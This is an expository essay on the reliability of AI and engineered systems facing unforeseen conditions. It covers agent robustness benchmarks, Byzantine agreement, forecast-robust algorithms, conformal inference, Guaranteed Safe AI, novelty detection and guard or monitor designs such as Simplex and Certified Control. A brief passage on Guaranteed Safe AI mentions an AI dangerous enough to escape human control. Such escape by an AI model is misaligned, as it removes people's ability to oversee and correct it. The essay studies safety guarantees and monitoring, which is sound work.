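The three studies mostly concern models that classify pictures. An AI agent also takes actions, so problems can come from its tools and instructions as well as its data. Rabanser and colleagues tested agents on two sets of tasks. The agents were built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The first set, GAIA, has 165 questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. The second, τ-bench, simulates customer service. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks, such as changing a booking, because earlier checks had found errors in the rest.

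Every agent attempted each task five times under normal conditions. The researchers then introduced three kinds of disturbance:

- **Faults.** Each call to a tool had a 20% chance of going wrong, most often through a timeout, a server error or a refusal because of too many requests.
- **Changed interfaces.** Data arrived with different field names, date formats or structure, so that "14:00:00" might become "2:00 PM".
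- **Reworded instructions.** A language model wrote five new versions of each task with the same meaning, adding the abbreviations, typing errors and sentence fragments of real users.

The robustness score for each kind of disturbance is the success rate under disturbance divided by the normal success rate, with a maximum of 1. An agent whose success rate falls from 90% to 81% scores 0.9. An agent that stays at 50% scores 1, although it succeeds far less often than the first agent does under disturbance. The score shows how much of an agent's normal success rate remains under disturbance, so a user choosing an agent also needs the success rates themselves.

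Rabanser and colleagues also measured consistency, because two agents with the same average can fail in different ways. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task, its consistency score for that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that always solves three tasks out of five and always fails the other two scores 1. An agent that solves each task on three attempts out of five scores 0.04. Both have a success rate of 60%, but an operator can keep the first agent away from the tasks it fails, while the second might fail on any task.

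Overall reliability is the average of robustness, consistency and predictability. The researchers base the predictability score on how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its results. They report safety separately because a good average could hide rare but severe harm. Over about two years of model releases, reliability rose much less than accuracy, with moderate gains in customer service and barely visible ones on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

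Most agents scored close to the maximum for robustness to faults and changed interfaces. But the fault test was milder than its 20% rate suggests, because the published pseudocode retries a failed call up to three times, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. Only 2.1% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) fail permanently, so about one in five runs of a ten-call task would contain a permanent failure.

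Rewording caused more trouble, though how much varied widely between models. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy in customer service, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the airline system allows only a few valid actions, which limits the damage from a slight misreading, whereas on the open web the same misreading can start a different search. An agent's apparent robustness in a tightly controlled setting may therefore not carry over to a looser one.

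After every task, the researchers also asked each agent how confident it was that it had succeeded. In recent models, average confidence was closer to the actual success rate. But an agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks could get its average right by reporting 70% every time, which wouldn't show which tasks it had failed. So they also measured how often an agent gave a success a higher rating than a failure. This generally improved in customer service, but on GAIA it didn't improve noticeably and got worse in some of the newest models. Users of those agents could roughly estimate how many answers were wrong, but not which ones.

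The experiment gives only a rough measure for each model. Each airline task makes up nearly 4% of the set, so the results can't distinguish an agent that fails on 1 task in 100 from one that fails on 1 in 1,000. The researchers also used a single control program for each set of tasks, and they warn that a different one could change the results considerably.

### Would enough capability solve the problem?

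Reliability needs attention separately from accuracy because agents with equal scores below 100% can still differ in when and how they fail. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be reliable, since it would be perfectly consistent and could rightly express complete confidence every time. But they consider this case irrelevant in practice. The agents they tested are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder tasks as models improve.

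They may even concede too much in their reply, because perfect accuracy on a test guarantees consistency only under the conditions of that test. Capability would remove the need for other evidence only if it extended to situations outside the test, and whether it does is the point in dispute.

A weaker form of the objection has some support, since greater capability probably helps with many surprises. BiT beat ResNet-50 under every disturbance, and many of Miller and colleagues' models followed the same trend. Among the agents, the most capable models from each company broke the fewest rules in customer service. The robustness score also leaves out the benefit of higher normal accuracy, because it divides by that accuracy. But the evidence doesn't support relying on capability alone, particularly since rewording an instruction still caused large losses in some agents.

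### Disturbances that somebody thought of

In all of these tests, the experimenters chose in advance what would go wrong, such as pixelation, timeouts or typing errors, so a good score is direct evidence only about those problems. Rabanser and colleagues say that their disturbances cover a limited part of what agents meet in use and omit, among other things, database migrations, new versions of software interfaces and changing document layouts. They also measured each kind of disturbance separately. Waymo's cars had coped with dark traffic signals in smaller power cuts, but those outages hadn't produced hundreds of requests for help at once.

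When testers choose the new conditions, the correct response is also easy to define. Rewording a question doesn't change its answer, and pixelating a picture of a dog doesn't change the correct label. When something unanticipated happens, it may be unclear what the system should do. If a bag has two valid labels because a customer reused the packaging, the machine may read both correctly but have no rule for choosing between them.

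Tests with known disturbances can also lose their value as evidence of how a system will cope with new conditions. Once developers know that a test includes blurred pictures, they can train on blurred pictures. The score will then rise whether the model has become better at recognising objects in general or only blurred ones.

Still, success with many different disturbances should be some evidence that a system will cope with new ones. A machine that reads blurred, crumpled, tilted and dimly lit labels probably relies on the print, which would also help with foil bags. Miller and colleagues found that the same trend often held across several changes of data, and they consider it reasonable to expect a trend found in one case to extend to similar cases. But their experiment with the two sorts of noise shows that it is hard to decide which cases are similar.

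Among the copies of ResNet-50, and among those of BiT, doing well on one distortion was only weakly related to doing well on another, and D'Amour and colleagues couldn't rule out that there was no relation. BiT as a whole still did better than ResNet-50 on every distortion. Doing well on many distortions is therefore better evidence for judging which type of system copes with surprises more often than for choosing between two near-identical systems.

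Even a long list of successes only loosely limits how many kinds of disturbance a model might fail on. Miller and colleagues used 19 artificial distortions. If a model coped with all 19, and they were a random sample of every kind of disturbance it could meet, then by the reasoning behind the rule of three it might still fail on up to about 15% of kinds, at 95% confidence. The sample isn't random, though, because testers choose disturbances that they can imagine and program.

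To test the argument, an independent group could devise 40 kinds of disturbance, publish 20 chosen at random, and keep the rest secret until developers had finished their systems. If systems that did well on the published kinds also did well on the secret ones, and did better than other systems with the same ordinary score, then success with known disturbances would be evidence about unknown ones. If their advantage disappeared on the secret kinds, they would mainly have learned to handle the published ones. The experiment would need many systems, because with only 15, a correlation below about 0.5 could easily be due to chance.

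Developers don't know the secret disturbances in advance, but someone still has to think of them. Testers could get closer to real surprises by collecting incidents that happen after a system is finished and replaying them on several systems with equal scores. Rabanser and colleagues make a similar recommendation, to retest regularly as software and data change. A depot could keep every parcel that puzzled its staff during the year and run them all through both suppliers' machines before renewing a contract. Each collection could test responses to surprises only once, because the suppliers could then train on it.

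## Can a guarantee cover errors that nobody has listed?

Even a secret set of disturbances has to come from somebody's imagination or experience, but some guarantees don't depend on a list. An engineer states a limit, such as how many machines may be faulty at once, and proves that the system behaves as required whatever happens within that limit. Similarly, a fuse cuts the power when the current exceeds a limit such as 13 amps, whether the cause is a jammed roller or a mouse in the wiring, so the electrician doesn't have to anticipate the cause. But the fuse doesn't protect against dangers that leave the current normal.

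### Agreement when one machine may do anything

Suppose three controllers each drive one section of the depot's belt, and a sensor signals them to stop when somebody climbs onto the belt. If one section stops while the next keeps running, the join between them becomes dangerous. All healthy controllers must therefore do the same thing, and if the sensor is healthy, they must follow its signal. Any one of the four components may be faulty, and a faulty one may send anything, including different messages to different receivers.

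*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) presents this as a story about generals who must agree on a plan by messenger although some of them are traitors. It shows that three components can't tolerate even one fault of this kind. If the belt had only two controllers, controller 1 might receive "stop" from the sensor while controller 2 reports that it received "run". Either controller 2 is misreporting or the sensor sent two different messages, and controller 1 can't tell which. It has to stop, in case the sensor is working correctly. By the same reasoning, a controller that receives "run" has to run, whatever the other one reports. So if a faulty sensor sends "stop" to one controller and "run" to the other, one section of the belt stops and the other keeps going.

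A third controller solves the problem. Each controller forwards the sensor's message to the other two, then follows the majority of the three messages it holds.

| What goes wrong | Messages held by controller 1 | Messages held by controller 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sensor correctly sends "stop", but controller 3 forwards "run" | stop, stop, run | stop, stop, run | Both stop |
| The sensor sends "stop" to controllers 1 and 3 and "run" to controller 2 | stop, run, stop | stop, run, stop | Both stop, and so does controller 3 |

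The proof works for any message the faulty component might send, so it holds whether the cause is a worn cable or something engineers have never seen. In general, tolerating m faulty components takes at least 3m + 1 components in total. The number of messages rises quickly, from nine per round of agreement with four components and one possible fault to 156 with seven components and two possible faults.

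The guarantee covers only whether the controllers agree, so they can all agree on something false. In the second row, they all stop even though there may be nobody on the belt, and a faulty sensor could also make them all run with somebody on it. Lamport and colleagues therefore recommend several sensors for an important input.

The proof also assumes that messages between healthy components arrive unchanged, and that the receiver can identify the sender and detect when a message is missing. Detecting a missing message requires a maximum delay and clocks that stay close together. If the components can sign their messages in a way that no other component can forge, three components are enough to tolerate one fault. A faulty machine could still produce a valid signature by chance, but with about four billion possible signatures, the probability is roughly one in four billion per attempt. If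 a person is tampering with the machine, the engineers need cryptographic signatures.

For unanticipated design faults, the limit on the number of faulty machines matters most. A common-cause failure can exceed that limit by making several machines fail at once. Ariane 5's two guidance units ran the same software and failed together, and two more identical units would have failed with them.

### Using a prediction without trusting it

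Machine-learning predictions can be wrong for reasons nobody has thought of, but an algorithm can limit the losses from relying on them. *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024, revised from a 2018 paper) shows how, using the ski-rental problem. A skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for b, but doesn't know how many days she will ski. If she knew, the least she could spend would be b or the number of days, whichever is smaller. Without a forecast, she can rent for b − 1 days and then buy, which never costs more than twice that minimum, and no fixed rule has a better guarantee.

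Suppose a program forecasts the number of days she will ski. The skier could follow it completely, buying on the first day if it forecasts b days or more and otherwise renting for as long as she skis. Her cost is then as low as possible when the forecast is right. If it is wrong, her cost could be any multiple of the lowest possible cost, because she might keep renting for years.

Kumar and colleagues use the forecast only to change the day she buys. They choose a setting λ between 0 and 1. She buys at the start of day λb if the forecast is for b days or more, and at the start of day b/λ otherwise, with either number rounded up. She then pays at most 1 + λ times the best cost if the forecast is right, and at most 1 + 1/λ times if it is wrong, however wrong it is. With λ = 0.5, these limits are 1.5 and 3. The next table shows some costs when buying costs 10.

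| Forecast days | Actual days | Best cost | Cost if she follows the forecast completely | Cost with λ = 0.5 | Multiple of best cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 14 | 1.4 |
| 30 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 14 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 30 | 10 | 30 | 29 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 29 | 2.9 |

The rule limits the worst case, but the second row shows that it can cost more than following a wrong forecast completely. It also raises the worst-case limit above the 2 she could guarantee without a forecast. This may be worthwhile if forecasts are usually right. If we weight the two limits by how often the forecast is right or wrong, their average for λ = 0.5 is below 2 when the forecast is wrong less than a third of the time. A more trusting skier might choose λ = 0.1, which gives limits of 1.1 when the forecast is right and 11 when it is wrong.

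A small error in the forecast also does limited damage. If η is the error in days, the cost is at most

(1 + λ) + η / ((1 − λ) × best cost)

times the best cost, or 1 + 1/λ times if that is smaller. With λ = 0.5, a best cost of 10 and a forecast that is two days out, the limit is 1.9.

The guarantee would hold even if a saboteur wrote the forecast, but it covers only errors in the forecast. Suppose the shop triples the price of skis on the fourth day. A skier who follows the rule with a correct forecast of 30 days rents for four days and then buys for 30, spending 34 in total. She could have bought the skis for 10 on the first day, so she pays 3.4 times the lowest possible cost, which is more than either limit allows. The method also needs a fallback that doesn't rely on the forecast and has a known, tolerable worst-case performance. In control systems, engineers can sometimes provide one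 by pairing an untrusted controller with a verified backup.

A proof can also contain a mistake. For a version of the rule that picks the buying day at random, the 2018 paper gave a slightly stricter limit than its proof supported. The corrected limit is larger by a factor of 1 + 1/b, or 1% if skis cost 100 times the daily rent. The error hardly matters for skis, but *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (2020) repeated the original figure before the correction. Lamport and colleagues gave a similar warning about their field, where they had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results.

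### A long-run error rate for any data

Suppose the depot's software forecasts a range for each day's parcel count that should contain the true number on 90% of days. Conformal inference sets the width of such ranges from the sizes of past errors. In its usual form, it assumes that the order of the days doesn't matter, so that tomorrow is as likely as any past day to bring a large error. That assumption fails if a retailer doubles the depot's traffic overnight.

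Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop the assumption and adjust the width after every result. Write α for the target rate of misses and α_t for the setting the software uses on day t, where a lower setting gives a wider range. Let err_t be 1 if the true number falls outside the range and 0 otherwise. The next setting is

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

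where γ controls the size of the adjustment. With a target of 10% and Gibbs and Candès' choice of γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the setting by 0.45 percentage points and a hit raises it by 0.05, so nine hits cancel out one miss. After T days, the actual rate of misses satisfies

|misses/T − α| ≤ (max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (γT)

This holds for any sequence of numbers, even if an opponent picks each one after seeing the range. The range becomes infinitely wide and can't miss if the setting falls below 0, and it becomes empty and can't hit if the setting rises above 1. In either case the setting then moves back toward the span from 0 to 1, which is possible only if hits and misses occur in roughly the target proportion.

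If the setting starts at 10%, the right-hand side is 181/T. After 1,000 days, the miss rate could still be as high as 28%. It takes 18,100 days, or about 50 years, to guarantee a rate within one percentage point of the target. With γ = 0.05, the wait falls to 1,900 days, but the width changes much more from day to day.

In practice the method can do much better than the bound. Gibbs and Candès applied it to the volatility of 12 stocks and published detailed results for four on which the non-adaptive method clearly failed. One was the mortgage company Fannie Mae, whose volatility went far outside the ordinary ranges during the 2008 financial crisis. Averaged over two-year windows, the adaptive ranges missed about as often as intended. But a window of 500 trading days allows 50 misses, which could all fall in the ten worst weeks of a crash.

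The guarantee therefore doesn't help with any one critical moment. For a single day, the right-hand side is 181, which rules nothing out because a miss rate can't exceed 1. If ten days in every thousand are critical, the software could miss on all ten and still meet its overall target of 10%. It could also meet the target with useless ranges, by giving an infinitely wide one on nine days out of ten and an empty one on the tenth. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker because it applies only on average over the stream of data. The method also needs the true answer after each forecast and has to keep running afterwards, so it suits parcel forecasts better than a decision that can destroy the system.

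Other guarantees concern recovery. In 1974 the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra described self-stabilising systems, which return to correct behaviour from any starting state. They recover whatever scrambled their memory, provided the disturbance stops and the program itself stays intact, but they may fail while recovering. This property would have helped the UK flight-plan system little in 2023, because the message switch sent the same damaging plan again every time engineers restored the connection.

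### How much is the limit worth?

All these guarantees have the form "if X holds, the system does what it should". Someone who relies on one also needs to know its assumption coverage, which is how likely X is to hold in use. Powell (2004), in *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality*, summarises this idea, which he introduced in 1992. The chance that the system has the required property is

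P(property) = P(property | X) × P(X) + ε

where ε accounts for cases in which the assumption is false and the system works anyway. Unless somebody can justify relying on such luck, the assumption coverage is an upper limit on how far the guarantee supports trust in the system.

Suppose each of the depot's four components has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being faulty on a given day, independently of the others. The proof assumes that at most one is faulty, and independent faults would break that assumption on about 6 days in a million. If there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance each day that a shared software fault affects all the components at once, the assumption fails on about 106 days in a million. With seven components, the proof could allow two faults. Independent faults would then break the assumption on only about 0.04 days in a million, but the shared fault would still break it on about 100.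 Writing one controller's software separately would help more, if that made the shared fault less likely to affect all the components.

A weaker assumption has higher coverage but makes the problem harder. Many systems assume that a faulty machine crashes, so that it stops and sends nothing. Under that assumption, a single backup can tolerate one fault. Tolerating one arbitrary fault takes four machines. Powell compares these designs for a ten-hour mission with machines that fail once in five years on average. A rough calculation from his figures, assuming independent faults, gives these numbers of system failures per million missions.

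| Design | No faults are crashes | 99% are crashes | 99.99% are crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One machine | 228 | 228 | 228 |
| Two machines, assuming crashes | 456 | 4.6 | 0.10 |
| Four machines, allowing any fault | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

If faulty machines never crash cleanly, two machines are worse than one, because either can bring down the system. But if more than about 99.94% of failures are clean crashes, two machines are safer than four, because there are fewer machines to go wrong. A guarantee that covers more unexpected errors is therefore not always the better choice, though choosing the narrower one takes very good evidence about how machines fail.

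Such evidence is hard to get. Driscoll, an engineer at Honeywell, says in *Murphy Was an Optimist* that designers call some kinds of failure "not credible" even though they are far more likely than the requirements allow. Testing an assumption has the same limits as testing a program, so engineers can't show by observation alone that an assumption fails at most once in a billion hours.

Designers can often make an assumption true by the way they build the system. Powell gives the example of a private communication line for each machine, which removes the shared network as a source of failures. In GUARDS, a 1990s project for computers in spacecraft, railways and nuclear propulsion, the assumptions depended on the number of machines. The design for four machines allowed for arbitrary faults. The design for three added message authentication, and the design for two assumed that machines would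 fail only by crashing and relied on machines that checked themselves.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving AI systems guarantees of this general form in environments much less orderly than a group of controllers. Such a guarantee has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that, in the world model, the AI meets the specification, or at least that the probability of a violation is below some limit.

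Suppose the depot buys a mobile robot that carries parcels among the staff. The specification might require the robot to be standing still whenever a person reaches it. The world model would describe the robot's brakes, its sensors and how people move, and the verifier would check the movements planned by the AI against both the specification and the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues say that the guarantee can hold even if nobody can interpret the AI, as long as the verifier can establish that its output is safe.

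The world model can contain a set of possible human behaviours rather than an exact prediction of what a person will do, and the verifier must check the specification for every behaviour in the set. Ideally, this set is an over-approximation, meaning it includes everything people might do and probably some things they never would. The proof would cover unlisted actions within that set, just as the Byzantine proof covers unlisted messages.

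The size of the set creates the same trade-off as in Powell's example. Suppose the robot can detect people ten metres away. If the model limits people to 2 metres a second, the robot has five seconds to stop. A colleague on a scooter at 5 metres a second leaves only two seconds, so the guarantee no longer applies. Raising the limit to 10 metres a second covers the scooter, but the robot must then be able to stop within a second, so it has to move much more slowly. If people can also step out from behind a shelf a metre away, there may be no useful speed at which the verifier can prove the robot safe.

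Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A machine-learned simulator that nobody can inspect ranks low. Models that human experts have fully checked rank higher, followed by models proven to correctly simplify the laws of physics. The top level needs no model, because the specification holds in every possible world. They suggest that designers might combine levels, with strong models of the equipment and weaker ones of society.

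Physics alone wouldn't have prevented the depot's problem with the foil bags. The laws of optics explain the glare, but a model that includes only matt parcels doesn't apply them to a mirror finish. Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar point about chemistry. Whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that physics alone doesn't supply.

### Does the world model just move the surprise?

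The main objection is that the world model can omit things that matter. If it assumes that everyone walks, a guarantee proved from it may not hold in a depot where people ride scooters, even if the proof is correct. The specification can also be incomplete. If it only prohibits hitting people, the robot could block a fire exit without violating it.

Bloomfield and Rushby share these doubts. In a June 2025 revision of their report, they call proposals for Guaranteed Safe AI "speculative". They argue that avoiding faults requires a strong understanding of a system's context and requirements, and a way to ensure that the system meets them, which they consider infeasible for machine learning at present. Part of this objection does not apply to the proposals, since a verifier can check an AI's output without explaining its inner workings, but the need to understand the context remains. They also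 say that in automated deduction generally, even when the reasoning is guaranteed to be valid, the soundness of the conclusions depends on the choice of premises.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply first that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so that a less reliable model leads to a weaker guarantee. In their simplest example, the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof covers n steps. The AI then meets the specification in the real world with probability at least

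(1 − ε)^n

With an ε of 1 in 10,000, the guarantee is about 90% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for 10,000. A robot that takes one step a second for a year needs an ε of about 1 in 3 billion for a 99% guarantee. The formula works only if someone can justify the value of ε, which is again a matter of assumption coverage. A team that never thought of scooters may also set ε too low. Dalrymple and colleagues want models to handle uncertainty that nobody can assign a probability to, but including more possibilities makes the proof harder, as it does for the robot.

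Dalrymple and colleagues' second reply is that an AI system dangerous enough to escape human control would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, which is possible only if the world is predictable enough for accurate models to exist. This seems right, but the AI might have an accurate model that people can't inspect, and Dalrymple and colleagues accept that there may be a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability in models of human behaviour. The argument also doesn't cover accidents, such as the parcel robot injuring someone because neither it nor its designers had an accurate model.

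Their best reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. After the loss of Ariane 5, the inquiry board recommended searching the software for implicit assumptions, because an unwritten assumption is difficult to check. But an explicit assumption can still be false, and the most dangerous omissions are the ones that nobody notices while writing the model.

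They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later reduced the rate to below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports investing in theory, but engineers learned much of what a bridge has to withstand from bridges that collapsed.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an online reply by supporters, treats two critiques as the most substantial: an essay by Andrew Dickson on the limits of formal verification, and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. In the discussion of that reply, a critic asked how anyone could construct a sound over-approximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. That is much harder than putting an upper bound on how fast people can run, and Dalrymple and colleagues offer only general methods for it. Martinez Suñe, who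 defends the approach, responded to a different criticism, that it promises a failure rate of zero. He pointed out that the specification can allow a small probability of harm. This makes the goal more realistic but doesn't make the probability easier to estimate.

In early 2025, even a supporter of the proposal agreed that it had no compelling demonstrations, and pointed to projects funded by ARIA, the British research agency where Dalrymple worked, as future tests. Dalrymple and colleagues expect advances in automated theorem proving to make verification much easier. Such advances would help show that an AI meets its specification in a given model, but only observing the world can show that the model includes scooters.

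Progress therefore seems most likely where engineers control the environment or can describe it completely. Dalrymple and colleagues cite aircraft controllers as a case where people have built adequate models by hand. Computer software is also promising because a program interacts largely with other programs, which have defined rules. A commenter in the same discussion who was otherwise sceptical thought software security was worth pursuing. Progress seems least likely for a general-purpose assistant that advises millions of people, because engineers can neither control nor fully describe the situations in which it is used.

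Monitoring an AI at run time is useful even to somebody who believes in the guarantee, although one critic there also argued that it would be pointless. The guarantee is conditional, and monitoring can check whether its condition still holds. If the depot's robot detects something moving at 5 metres a second, the proof for 2 metres a second no longer applies, and the robot can slow down at once. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves want the relevant parts of the world model to be monitorable during use. Kopetz (2004) recommends that designers also plan what a system should do when its assumptions about faults turn out to be wrong, which he calls a "never-give-up" strategy.

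## Can a system notice an unforeseen situation and stay safe in it?

A robot can easily check a limit that its designers wrote down, such as people moving at no more than 2 metres a second. But the sorting machine's supplier never wrote down the assumption that parcels have matt surfaces. To treat foil bags with special care, the machine would have to detect that they are unlike the parcels in its tests. Otherwise the depot needs protection that works even if the problem goes undetected.

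### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A novelty detector scores how unfamiliar each input is and flags those whose score passes a threshold. The simplest detectors use the classifier's confidence. If the label reader gives its best guess at a postcode a probability of only 40%, the picture may well be unusual. Other detectors use the long list of numbers that a neural network converts each picture into on the way to its answer, and measure how far this list is from the lists for the training pictures. Still others use a separate network trained to compress and rebuild ordinary pictures, and treat a poor copy as a sign of novelty.

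Any of these methods can miss a foil bag. A reader that mistakes a reflection for a label may assign very high confidence to the postcode it finds there. A network that never needed surface texture to read labels may ignore it, so its numbers for a foil bag closely resemble those for a white box. A network that copies pictures well may also copy the foil bag well.

Engineers usually set the threshold with familiar inputs, which are plentiful. Suppose the detector flags 1% of ordinary parcels and 90% of foil bags, and foil bags make up 0.1% of the traffic. Out of 100,000 parcels, it flags 90 of the 100 foil bags and 999 ordinary parcels. Only about one in 12 flagged parcels is a foil bag, so staff may stop taking the flags seriously. If they sort every flagged parcel correctly, the foil bags that the machine handles alone fall from 0.1% to 0.01% of the traffic. With a tested failure rate of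 1 in 10,000, the worst-case limit then falls from 1.1 to 0.2 failures per 1,000. But this result depends on the 90% detection rate, which nobody can measure for a kind of parcel that nobody has thought of.

Detection also has theoretical limits. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) proves that in several settings, a detector that learns from familiar examples can't be relied on to come close to the best possible performance. The depot example shows roughly why. A useful detector has to let ordinary-looking parcels through, but some of them have new problems, such as a postcode that has moved to another chute since the label was printed. A detector that sees only the picture can't flag such a parcel without also flagging all the others that look like it. However, Fang and colleagues also find that some conditions behind their theorems may not hold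 in practice.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the earlier theory too pessimistic, since detectors work reasonably well in practice. They distinguish a strict standard, under which the same number of training examples must be enough for every case, from a looser one, under which the number can depend on the case. Several negative results become positive under the looser standard. This helps the depot manager only a little, because enough pictures might produce a good detector, but she couldn't know in advance how many she would need.

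### Declining to answer

A machine that can pass doubtful cases to staff handles a smaller share of cases, called its coverage, but is more accurate on the ones it keeps. Suppose the label reader misreads ten parcels in 10,000, mostly ones it read with low confidence.

| Confidence required | Parcels the machine sorts | Errors | Errors per 1,000 sorted | Parcels left to staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
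| None | 10,000 | 10 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 90% | 9,800 | 4 | 0.4 | 200 |
| 99% | 9,000 | 1 | 0.1 | 1,000 |

Passing the first 200 parcels to staff removes six errors, while passing the next 800 removes only three. Even this benefit depends on the machine being less confident when it is wrong. If its confidence were unrelated to its errors, giving staff a tenth of the parcels would leave the error rate at about 1 in 1,000. The tests by Rabanser and colleagues showed that AI agents' confidence is not yet a dependable guide to which web-research tasks they have failed.

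Staff also need time to handle the parcels the machine declines. If it declined every foil bag on the day the retailer started using them, staff could fall behind, as Waymo's remote assistants did during the blackout.

Some learners are far stricter about when they decline to answer. In *Reliable learning in challenging environments*, Balcan, Hanneke and colleagues study learners that guarantee individual answers instead of an average error rate. Such a learner starts with a set of candidate rules and discards any that contradict a training example. It guarantees an answer only if all the remaining rules agree on it.

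Suppose one of the depot's rollers jams above some unknown weight. Parcels of up to 12 kg have passed, and parcels of 15 kg or more have jammed. Any limit between 12 and 15 kg fits these results. All of these limits imply that a 10 kg parcel will pass and a 20 kg parcel will jam, but they disagree about 13.5 kg, so the learner doesn't certify an answer there. Balcan and colleagues prove that no learner with the same guarantee can certify more cases, because limits that fit the results give conflicting answers in the remaining ones.

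The guarantee holds however the mix of parcels changes. If every parcel next month weighs 13.5 kg, the learner will certify none of its answers rather than certify a wrong one. For some simple families of rules, Balcan and colleagues also calculate how much coverage remains after conditions change. For inputs that an attacker may have altered, their learner reports how large a change its answer can withstand and still be correct. Many other robustness guarantees promise only that the answer won't change, so a reader that gave every parcel the same postcode would satisfy them.

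All this assumes that the true rule is among the candidates. If a foil bag clings to the roller and jams it at 10 kg, the true rule is not a weight limit, and the learner will certify a wrong answer. Adding rules about surfaces makes the assumption more likely to hold, but the candidates then disagree more often, which reduces coverage. If the candidates were large neural networks, they would probably agree on very little, because such networks can fit the same data in so many ways.

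### A simple controller behind a complex one

A guard is a simpler component that checks an algorithm at run time and can block or replace its output. It can prevent harm from an unfamiliar situation without detecting that the situation is unfamiliar.

*Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) summarises the Simplex design, which uses two controllers. One performs well but may be too complex to verify, and the other is simple and conservative. Designers define a safe region, which excludes outcomes such as collisions. Within it they define a smaller recovery region, from which the simple controller can always keep the system safe. When the system reaches the edge of the recovery region, the simple controller takes over. The Boeing 777 uses a similar arrangement, with a backup based on the control laws of the older 747.

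Suppose the depot's parcel robot is driving towards a wall at 2 metres a second, and its brakes can slow it by 1 metre a second every second. It needs 2 metres to stop. If switching controllers takes a tenth of a second, the robot travels another 20 centimetres before it starts braking, so the simple controller has to take over while the wall is still at least 2.2 metres away. This rule depends only on speed and distance, so it works whether the complex controller has a programming mistake, a fault learned in training or a problem nobody has ever seen.

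The rule could still fail if oil spills on the floor. If the oil halves the braking power, the robot needs 4 metres to stop, and the simple controller takes over too late. The rule could also fail at a glass partition, because a distance sensor that doesn't detect the glass never triggers the switch. The rule protects against errors in the complex controller's decisions, but not against problems with the floor or the sensor, which affect both controllers.

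The simple controller has to be small because verifying code takes a lot of work. Jackson and colleagues give the example of seL4, the core of an operating system. It has about 10,000 lines of code, but proving it correct took about 200,000 more lines and 25 to 30 person-years.

### Errors in a shared view of the world

In a self-driving car, working out what is on the road is usually harder than deciding what to do about it. If the guard relies on the main system's picture of the road and that picture leaves out a pedestrian, the guard will approve a path that hits the pedestrian. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore consider assured perception a neglected problem.

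Some systems can be kept safe by a guard that doesn't need the AI's view of the world. Bloomfield and Rushby describe an AI-controlled drone that is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace. Conventional navigation can track the drone's position, and conventional guidance can turn it back at the boundary. Designers can also change the task to make such a guard possible, for example by running a driverless shuttle bus on an isolated track, where it doesn't need to recognise cyclists.

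On ordinary roads, a simple guard can detect hazards with a cruder model of the scene than the main system uses, treating everything solid as an obstacle with a safety margin around it. This could help with failures like the one in Arizona in March 2018, when an Uber self-driving car killed a woman who was walking with a bicycle. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and never correctly predicted her path. A guard that only had to detect an obstacle would not have needed a stable classification, though it might also have braked for harmless objects.

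### Making the controller supply the evidence

Jackson and colleagues want a guard for a self-driving car to be simple enough to verify, to intervene only when necessary and to prevent accidents across a wide range of normal conditions. They argue that a conventional guard can't do all three. For example, a guard might use lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, but falling snow reflects some of them. If the guard brakes only when at least 10% of the readings are close, it will miss a motorcycle that fills a smaller part of the view. Making it sensitive enough to detect the motorcycle may cause it to brake for snow on an empty road. Software could filter out the snowflakes, but the guard would then be difficult to verify.

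In Certified Control, the complex main system does the filtering and then must justify its proposed action to a small monitor by submitting a certificate with the action and the sensor readings that support it. Each sensor signs its readings electronically, so the main system can select readings but not invent them.

To drive straight on through snow, the car's main system sends the monitor laser readings from far down the road. Each reading is physical evidence that nothing blocked the laser's path. The monitor checks that the readings lie beyond the car's stopping distance, cover the whole lane and are close enough together that no obstacle above a certain size could fit between them. It doesn't have to interpret the scene, just as someone can check a completed sudoku without being able to solve one. If the evidence is inadequate, the monitor blocks the action or replaces it with a safer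 one.

In *Certified Control*, an earlier version of the paper, Chow, Richmond and colleagues describe trials with a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled car, using confetti as snow and coloured tape as lane markings. They also tried certificates for lane-keeping, in which the main system submits a camera image and its proposed lane lines. One version used laser readings to check that the lines were on the ground, which would rule out a stripe on the side of a lorry.

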